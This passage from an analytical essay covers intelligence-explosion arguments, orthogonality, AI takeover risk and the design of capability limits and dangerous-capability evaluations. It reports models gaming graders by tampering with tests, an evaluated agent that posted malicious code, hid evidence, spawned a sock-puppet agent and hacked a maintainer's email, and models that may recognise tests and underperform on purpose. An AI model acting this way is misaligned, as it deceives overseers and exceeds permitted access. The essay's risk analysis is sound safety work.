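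4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Line 1 describes a machine that is better than people at everything, but the argument uses this breadth only to get to line 3. A machine that surpassed people at designing machines but couldn't hold a conversation would start the same process. But line 5 would no longer follow, because only skill at designing machines has to grow. To conclude that the machines would also outdo people at science or warfare, we need another premise linking design skill to those abilities.

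The philosopher David Chalmers worked out what this premise has to be. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first states the argument in terms of intelligence, and admits that this version assumes intelligence is a real property that we can compare between systems. He then restates it without that assumption, using two capacities:

- **G** is a self-amplifying capacity. People can create a system with more of it than they have, and a system with 10% more of it than another can create systems with at least 10% more of it than the other can. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate. His G is not the psychologists' g.
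- **H** is a capacity that we care about, such as the ability to do science or to make weapons. The link is that a large enough increase in G will bring H to any given level.

Suppose people can build a system with 10% more programming ability than they have, and each system can build another that is 10% better than itself. The 49th system will have more than 100 times human programming ability. If some dangerous ability appears only when programming ability reaches 1,000 times the human level, it will take 73 systems to get there.

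The process could also level off. If the first system improves on people by 10%, the next improves on the first by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, no system will ever be more than about 21% above the human level. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the hypothesis rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally whether intelligence is one capacity or many.

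Chalmers's argument also has a measurement problem. "10% more programming ability" makes sense only on a ratio scale, and he concedes that an argument that works with one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail with another, such as the logarithm of the first. Programming ability is easier to measure than intelligence, since we can at least time how long a programming job takes, but someone still has to justify the choice of measure.

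### How strong must the link be?

The link between G and H is much weaker than the unity assumption. H can lag far behind G, and the two need to go together in only one type of system. A system with high G doesn't even need H if it can create another system that has it. In Chalmers's example, skill at design probably doesn't make a system happy, but it might well help the system create happy ones. Similarly, an AI that was superb at AI research but knew no biology might be able to train another AI to be an expert biologist.

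An explosion could therefore happen even in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each skill takes separate work, if AI did that work for the developers. But the automated developers might lack something they needed, such as laboratory results that nobody has collected, and good programming couldn't make up for that. Chalmers calls this kind of failure a correlation obstacle. He leaves open how closely the capacities would go together, and people still disagree about it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses whether an explosion could be stopped by a shortage of data, or by AI that excels in the lab but not in the real world. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks neither would stop it.

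Recent versions of Good's argument start from AI research alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether AI that speeds up AI research could set off a runaway feedback loop. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the loop as one in which a higher score on Epoch's general index leads to more AI research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the score further.

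Using the general index as a proxy for research ability could mislead. A model might raise its score by getting better at questions about videos, which would do little for research. A direct measure of research ability would fit the argument better, and the evidence on that ability is mixed. Leading models did poorly in Epoch's test of AI research, but METR judged that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's progress. Davidson takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and as moderate evidence for an explosion afterwards.

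Someone can also expect an intelligence explosion without thinking that today's models have human-like abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

### Would a superintelligence reconsider its goals?

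An explosion of ability is dangerous only if the resulting AI does something harmful with it. Good thought that people would have no need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that it might not be docile:

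1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Line 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It allows for a brilliant machine that cares only about making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" changes its meaning between lines 1 and 2. In line 1 it means general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. In line 2 it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. They think each line is true when read in its own sense, but then the conclusion doesn't follow. So they try using the same sense in both.

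If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both lines, they doubt line 2, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and an AI that far exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to as well. If it means only instrumental intelligence in both lines, they doubt line 1. An ordinary Go program looks for good moves and knows nothing of the world beyond the board, so it isn't a threat.

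To become a threat, a greatly improved Go program would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. To do that, it would have to be able to think about its situation beyond the board. But Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

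*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), gives the best reply. It argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both lines. Considering things beyond the board helps a Go program win, so a program that considers its off switch is still only looking for means to its end. Häggström then distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether anything matters more than winning, but it would need a standard by which to decide. Its only standard is how many games it wins, and by that standard nothing does matter more. Greater intelligence would make the program surer of this, just as it makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

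For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser would normally refuse to change its goal to protecting ecosystems, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful AI threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promising a mountain of paperclips if it did. He also leaves open whether objective moral truths exist that might change the goals of any sufficiently intelligent being.

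Häggström's argument is stronger than Müller and Cannon's. They support their view by pointing out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. This describes how abilities and motives go together in people, so using it to predict what a machine would do relies on the human-template assumption. An AI could be good at seeing the wider situation without having any tendency to question its goals.

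Häggström's reply also has a gap, because it starts with an AI that has a single fixed goal. A language model gets its tendencies from training, and developers don't write a goal such as "make paperclips" into it. His argument shows that being able to reflect wouldn't necessarily make an AI safe, but someone still has to explain why the AI would have dangerous goals in the first place.

Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They object to the step from there to superintelligence and extinction.

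### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano's explanation of where dangerous goals could come from doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence. He helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

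Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave as their reason at the event that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as teaching it to help people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

Suppose that on a hard programming task, a model passes the tests 30% of the time if it works honestly and gets past the grader 50% of the time if it tampers with the tests. If training rewards every pass and treats detected cheating like any other failure, tampering receives more reward on average, so training will encourage it. A grader that missed only 20% of the tampering would reverse this. But honest work is least likely to succeed on the hardest tasks, and people may also find cheating hardest to spot on those tasks.

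Christiano gave an example from an evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. An AI agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. When the people who maintained the project got in its way, it hid the evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked a maintainer's email. We can't infer from one incident how often models behave like this. But the agent needed only a few skills, mainly programming, deception and breaking into accounts, and it could have done the same thing without being any good at laboratory work.

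Christiano's explanation of why an AI might turn against people does not assume that intelligence is a single general ability, but his forecast of when this might happen does require AI to have broad abilities. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by Patel, he sees a reasonable chance that within a year companies will produce AI that is much better than people "at almost everything". He estimates the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of a takeover in that time at closer to 10% than 1%.

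He doesn't infer this breadth from success on one kind of task. His main short-term worry, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI development is itself becoming automated. He therefore relies on something like Chalmers's link between AI research and everything else. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, his evidence includes METR's finding about Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. METR's finding bears directly on AI research, but the mathematics is weaker evidence because skill at proving theorems may not carry over to research that depends on experiments.

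Other forecasters give different odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. If Christiano's forecast is too early, the problem with training will remain, but developers will have longer to solve it.

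### Intelligence without power

The best-known case for lower risk is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the world as electricity did, over decades, while people stay in control. They reject the single-scale assumption, at least for comparisons between species. But most of their case depends on distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as people did thousands of years ago, but knowledge, tools and technology have made them far more powerful.

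On this view, a very capable AI doesn't automatically have much power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and to let a system handle important matters only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also think trained people are already close to the ceiling in some abilities, such as forecasting elections and other events, and persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, Chalmers's link fails for these abilities, because H levels off however high G goes.

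A ceiling is plausible for elections, which depend partly on chance, but less so for breaking into computers, where an attacker can in principle find any flaw that exists. Slow adoption fits the evidence from ordinary work, where none of the models Hong tried met Epoch's standard for an employee. But a feedback loop in AI research needs only a few AI companies to adopt AI, and they have strong reasons to do so quickly.

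Christiano's argument also casts doubt on the trial period. A model trained to get high scores may do well in a trial because it is good at passing trials. And in the GitHub incident, nobody gave the agent permission to read the maintainer's email. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that good computer security should stop both human and AI intruders, and that defenders can use AI too. This is sensible, but it assumes that defenders will keep up.

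None of this depends on whether intelligence is a single ability or many. On either theory, a genius in a locked cell has little power but would be dangerous if the lock were weak.

### Do realists and pluralists fear different things?

Oldenburg and colleagues think theories of intelligence matter more than this. They argue that realists, who believe in one universal capacity, see superintelligence as the main danger. Realists expect an AI rising on a single scale to eventually surpass people and be able to pursue its goals in every domain. Pluralists, by contrast, worry about the harms particular systems already cause in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal courts, lost jobs and misinformation. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers take both kinds of danger seriously.

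Some well-known people fit this pattern. Bostrom puts minds on one scale and fears superintelligence, while Bender rejects the whole concept and worries about underpaid workers and unaccountable officials. Narayanan and Kapoor fit it fairly well too. But Hendrycks, Bengio and their co-authors reject the assumption that intelligence is a single thing, and Bengio is among the most prominent people warning of catastrophe.

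People who expect an intelligence explosion can also worry about several different risks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) covers AI takeover, new destructive technologies, the concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and damage to how people form their beliefs.

This pattern doesn't follow logically from the two views. A realist who thinks that today's models rank low on the scale has good reason to worry about courts that use them now. A pluralist can fear that a model with one extraordinary ability will help someone to kill millions of people. Oldenburg and colleagues' table is circular here too, because it lists the risks that researchers emphasise among the signs of each view.

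### When six abilities matter

Giving up the unity assumption should still change how likely we think each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose an AI could take over only if it had six abilities, such as planning over months, breaking into computers, deceiving people, getting money, copying itself and controlling machinery. Suppose also that by some date it has a 90% chance of having each one.

If the abilities always come together, the AI has either all six or none, and the chance that it has all six is 0.9. If they are independent, the chance is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 0.53.

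Suppose six abilities could each cause a catastrophe alone, perhaps by helping someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, and an AI has a 0.1 chance of having each one. If the AI has either all six or none, its chance of having at least one is 0.1. If the abilities are independent, its chance of having none is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so its chance of having at least one is about 0.47.

| What the harm needs | Independent abilities | Abilities that come together |
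|---|---|---|
| All of six abilities, each with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Any one of six abilities, each with probability 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.1 |

So if the dangerous abilities arise independently rather than together, a takeover is less likely and a catastrophe from a single ability is more likely. The AI has 0.6 of these abilities on average either way, but if they are independent, it is more likely to have at least one and very unlikely to have all six.

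Whether the abilities come together affects the chance of takeover much more when each ability is improbable. If each of the six has a probability of 0.1, the chance of having them all is 0.1 if they come together but one in a million if they are independent.

Real models are probably somewhere in between, because their scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but not perfectly. If each column of the table has a 50% chance of being right, the risk is 0.72 for the harm that needs all six abilities and 0.28 for the harm that needs any one. A takeover would probably be far worse than most catastrophes that need only one ability, so these probabilities alone don't show which danger deserves more attention.

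Whether abilities develop independently also affects when harms become possible. If six abilities become dangerous one per year from 2027 to 2032, a harm that requires only one of them, whichever it is, becomes possible in 2027, while a harm that requires all six becomes possible in 2032. If all six become dangerous in 2029, both harms become possible that year.

People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities. If a group of criminals already has four of the six abilities a plan needs, the AI has to supply only the other two, and the chance that it has both is 0.81 even if the two are independent. Uneven abilities are therefore less of an obstacle to capable people misusing an AI than to an AI acting alone, which might also get around its weaknesses by hiring people or using other models. Developers are also working to remove many of those weaknesses, because customers will pay for an AI that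 can plan for months and operate machinery.

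## How should dangerous capabilities be tested if ability is uneven?

A developer that wants to stop before a model becomes dangerous has to decide what to measure. It could cap the model's overall capability until its safeguards are good enough. Or it could run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do specific harmful things, such as help make a weapon, and set a threshold for each. If models' abilities always rose together, the choice would hardly matter, because one overall score would show how close a model was to every threshold.

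### A limit on overall capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

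Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average it was as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss that appears in the scaling laws, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

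The idea came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of text. He also published OpenAI's scores. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that these fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, while successive models gained fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. The scores must be logarithms of perplexity, since perplexity itself can't be below 1.

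Pachocki's argument comes close to the unity assumption, and OpenAI's record partly supports it, since very different skills arrived as prediction improved. But a safety limit has to be in place before a dangerous skill appears, and the curve doesn't show when that will happen. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, remarks that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

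Scores from different models can also be hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.83, a gap almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Measuring loss per character would remove this gap, but companies also test on different texts.

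Perplexity alone can't express a limit relative to people either, because nobody knows what score would match a person's overall ability. Altman and Brockman suggest basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more practical. They don't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies really must prove their safeguards first, but nobody can hold them to that requirement without a checker.

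### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but gave three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His first objection is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems and writing working code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index.

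| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule banning any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Loss was also a poor guide to capability at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

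Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose the test sample is half novels and half computer code, and a model has a loss of 1.0 on novels and 0.8 on code, for an average of 0.9. If the company trains the next version on fewer novels, that version's loss on novels might rise to 1.2 and its average to 1.0. The new version would be further from the limit but just as good at writing programs, including ones that break into computers.

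His third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This fits Christiano's warning about models that learn to game their grading.

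These are good reasons not to rely on loss alone. But Pachocki called for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he could accept all three and add a test of the finished model. Kaplan's first objection also has nothing to do with uneven ability. It shows that Epoch's index, which covers the finished model, is a better overall score than loss, but the index is still a single number.

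Kaplan's alternative combines a general score for the finished model with separate measures of two specific dangers. He wants companies to test whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Counting computation

Some laws use a much cruder overall measure, the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. This measure is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

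But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a threshold of 10²⁶ can therefore miss capable models. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

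A lower threshold will become outdated too. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN worries that this undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replies that McCandlish was talking about most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing. The worry is still reasonable for any agreement meant to last for years.

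Perplexity falls when pretraining becomes more efficient, even if the amount of computing stays the same. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers it a much better guide than computing alone, though not necessarily the right basis for limits.

### How well can an index stand in for a specific test?

Suppose a regulator wants to use a good general index that covers the finished model to judge whether a model is unusually good at something dangerous, such as finding security flaws. How much the index helps depends on its correlation, r, with that ability. Assume that the index and the ability are jointly normal across models. Each then follows a bell curve, and so does the ability among models with the same index score.

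Models with an average index score will then have average dangerous ability as a group, with a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of all models. If r is 0.68, as it typically is between benchmarks in different categories, this factor is 0.73. A model one ordinary standard deviation above average in the dangerous ability is therefore 1/0.73, or 1.36, of these smaller deviations above average. If the ability follows a bell curve, about 9% of models with an average index score will be above that level.

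| Correlation between index and ability | Chance that a model with an average index is at least one standard deviation above average in the ability | Chance that a model one standard deviation above average on the index is below average in the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 28% |
| 0.68 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 0.07% | 0.1% |

The middle column gives the regulator's risk of missing a dangerous model, and the right-hand column gives the risk of a false alarm. A regulator who knew nothing about a model would assume a 16% chance that it was at least one standard deviation above average in a given dangerous ability. If the correlation between that ability and the index is 0.68, learning that the model's index score is average reduces the chance only to 9%. If there are six dangerous abilities, and they vary independently among models with the same index score, a model with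 an average score has a 42% chance of being that strong in at least one.

The index could replace the specific test for many purposes at 0.95, but at 0.68 it is useful mainly for deciding which models to test first.

These figures are only illustrative. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, and an ability may not become dangerous at exactly one standard deviation above average. The correlation of 0.68 is between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. An index that averages many benchmarks may predict most abilities better, but it may be worse at predicting a rare one, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment.

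The correlation is also likely to be lower among the leading models, which regulators worry about most, because their index scores are close together. If those scores vary half as much as the scores of all models, a correlation of 0.68 falls to 0.42.

### Separate thresholds

Major developers have set thresholds for particular dangers instead of one overall limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has one threshold for automating AI research and another for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, had separate levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to add stronger safeguards against that danger.

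In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as crossing a lower threshold, for known weapons. Anthropic couldn't have made both judgments using a single limit on overall capability. A developer needs different safeguards for a model that might help someone copy a known weapon than for one that might help design a new one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

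Even a specific threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's report concluded that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk from automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in several ways.

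Setting a threshold for each field doesn't remove the problem of uneven ability, because models can be uneven within a field too. In AI research, for example, they can speed up the work without being able to invent a new training method.

### From test scores to the laboratory

The same problem arises in biology, where language models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

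Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models of the time with their safety filters turned off. The rest had only the internet. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use.

Three of the tasks made up the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

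Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies differ in more than the setting, so comparing them can't establish exactly how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory. But someone who had seen only the computer results would probably have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory.

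The transcripts Hong and colleagues collected suggest one reason. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, and 69% of the people with AI succeeded at that task, compared with 55% of those without. For the cloning task, which required particular DNA fragments, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

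AI may still have helped people in the trial. Those with AI got at least slightly further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect a benefit even if AI had doubled their chances.

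The models Hong and colleagues tested also date from mid-2025. The results are therefore good evidence that a high test score can overstate practical help, but weak evidence about how much Mythos 5.2 would help.

### When is a failure reassuring?

An isolated success, such as a model beating experts on a virology test, doesn't justify the alarming conclusion that a beginner could use the model to make a virus. The test covers what the model knows, but the beginner also needs steady hands, sterile technique and the patience to repeat a procedure that keeps failing.

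The opposite mistake is to be reassured by an odd failure. A model that suggests the wrong DNA sequence could still help someone who wants a weapon, because a user with some training could spot the mistake, or get the sequence from other software and use the model for everything else.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence of safety only if the harm requires the ability the model lacks and neither people nor other tools can supply it. The testers must also have tried hard to get the model to succeed. OpenAI tripled its model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by changing two settings, and a test of weapons knowledge could underestimate a model just as badly. A success is most alarming when it removes the last obstacle for someone who can already do the rest. Testers can look for such obstacles by listing the steps an attack requires and rating what each one demands, as ADeLe does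 for ordinary tasks.

Judgments about catastrophic risk can depend on testing capabilities well. In July 2026, Anthropic's position was that its models' misalignment, their tendency to act against people's intentions, posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published that October, assessed this claim. The reviewers thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

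This reasoning doesn't need the folk theory, since a model that clearly lacks one of the abilities a takeover requires can't carry it out alone. But it requires measuring those abilities accurately. Suppose a company estimates from tests that its model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe without being caught, and suppose there is a 10% chance that the model would do so if it could. The risk is then 0.1%. If the tests missed an ability and the chance that the model could do it is really 30%, the risk is 3%, even with the same motives and safeguards.

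Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, that their abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that they might recognise tests more often than the company realises. A model that recognises a test could do badly on purpose, so a poor result would not show that it lacked the ability.

### What each design misses

A limit on overall capability misses systems that are dangerous in one way and ordinary in others. The extreme case is a specialised program, such as one that designs proteins. It might help someone make a toxin, but it may not be able to predict English text, so a limit based on perplexity wouldn't apply to it. An overall limit can also miss what people add after the measurement, such as a better harness or access to laboratory robots.

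Separate thresholds for each ability miss dangers that nobody has listed and dangers that come from combining abilities. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for hacking, deception and AI research, but still be good enough at all three to carry out a plan that needs only moderate skill at each. The tests also take time and expert staff, so a developer can't run them all every day, and a model may cross a threshold between rounds.

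An overall index can help a company decide when to test. If a company repeated its specific tests whenever the index had risen by five points, the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 would have triggered four rounds of testing, whereas a rule based on loss would have triggered none. According to Faisal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for AI research. That would leave time to run the tests before the model could help build its successor. Waiting wouldn't help with a danger that none of the tests covers, and a higher index score does little to show what that danger might be.
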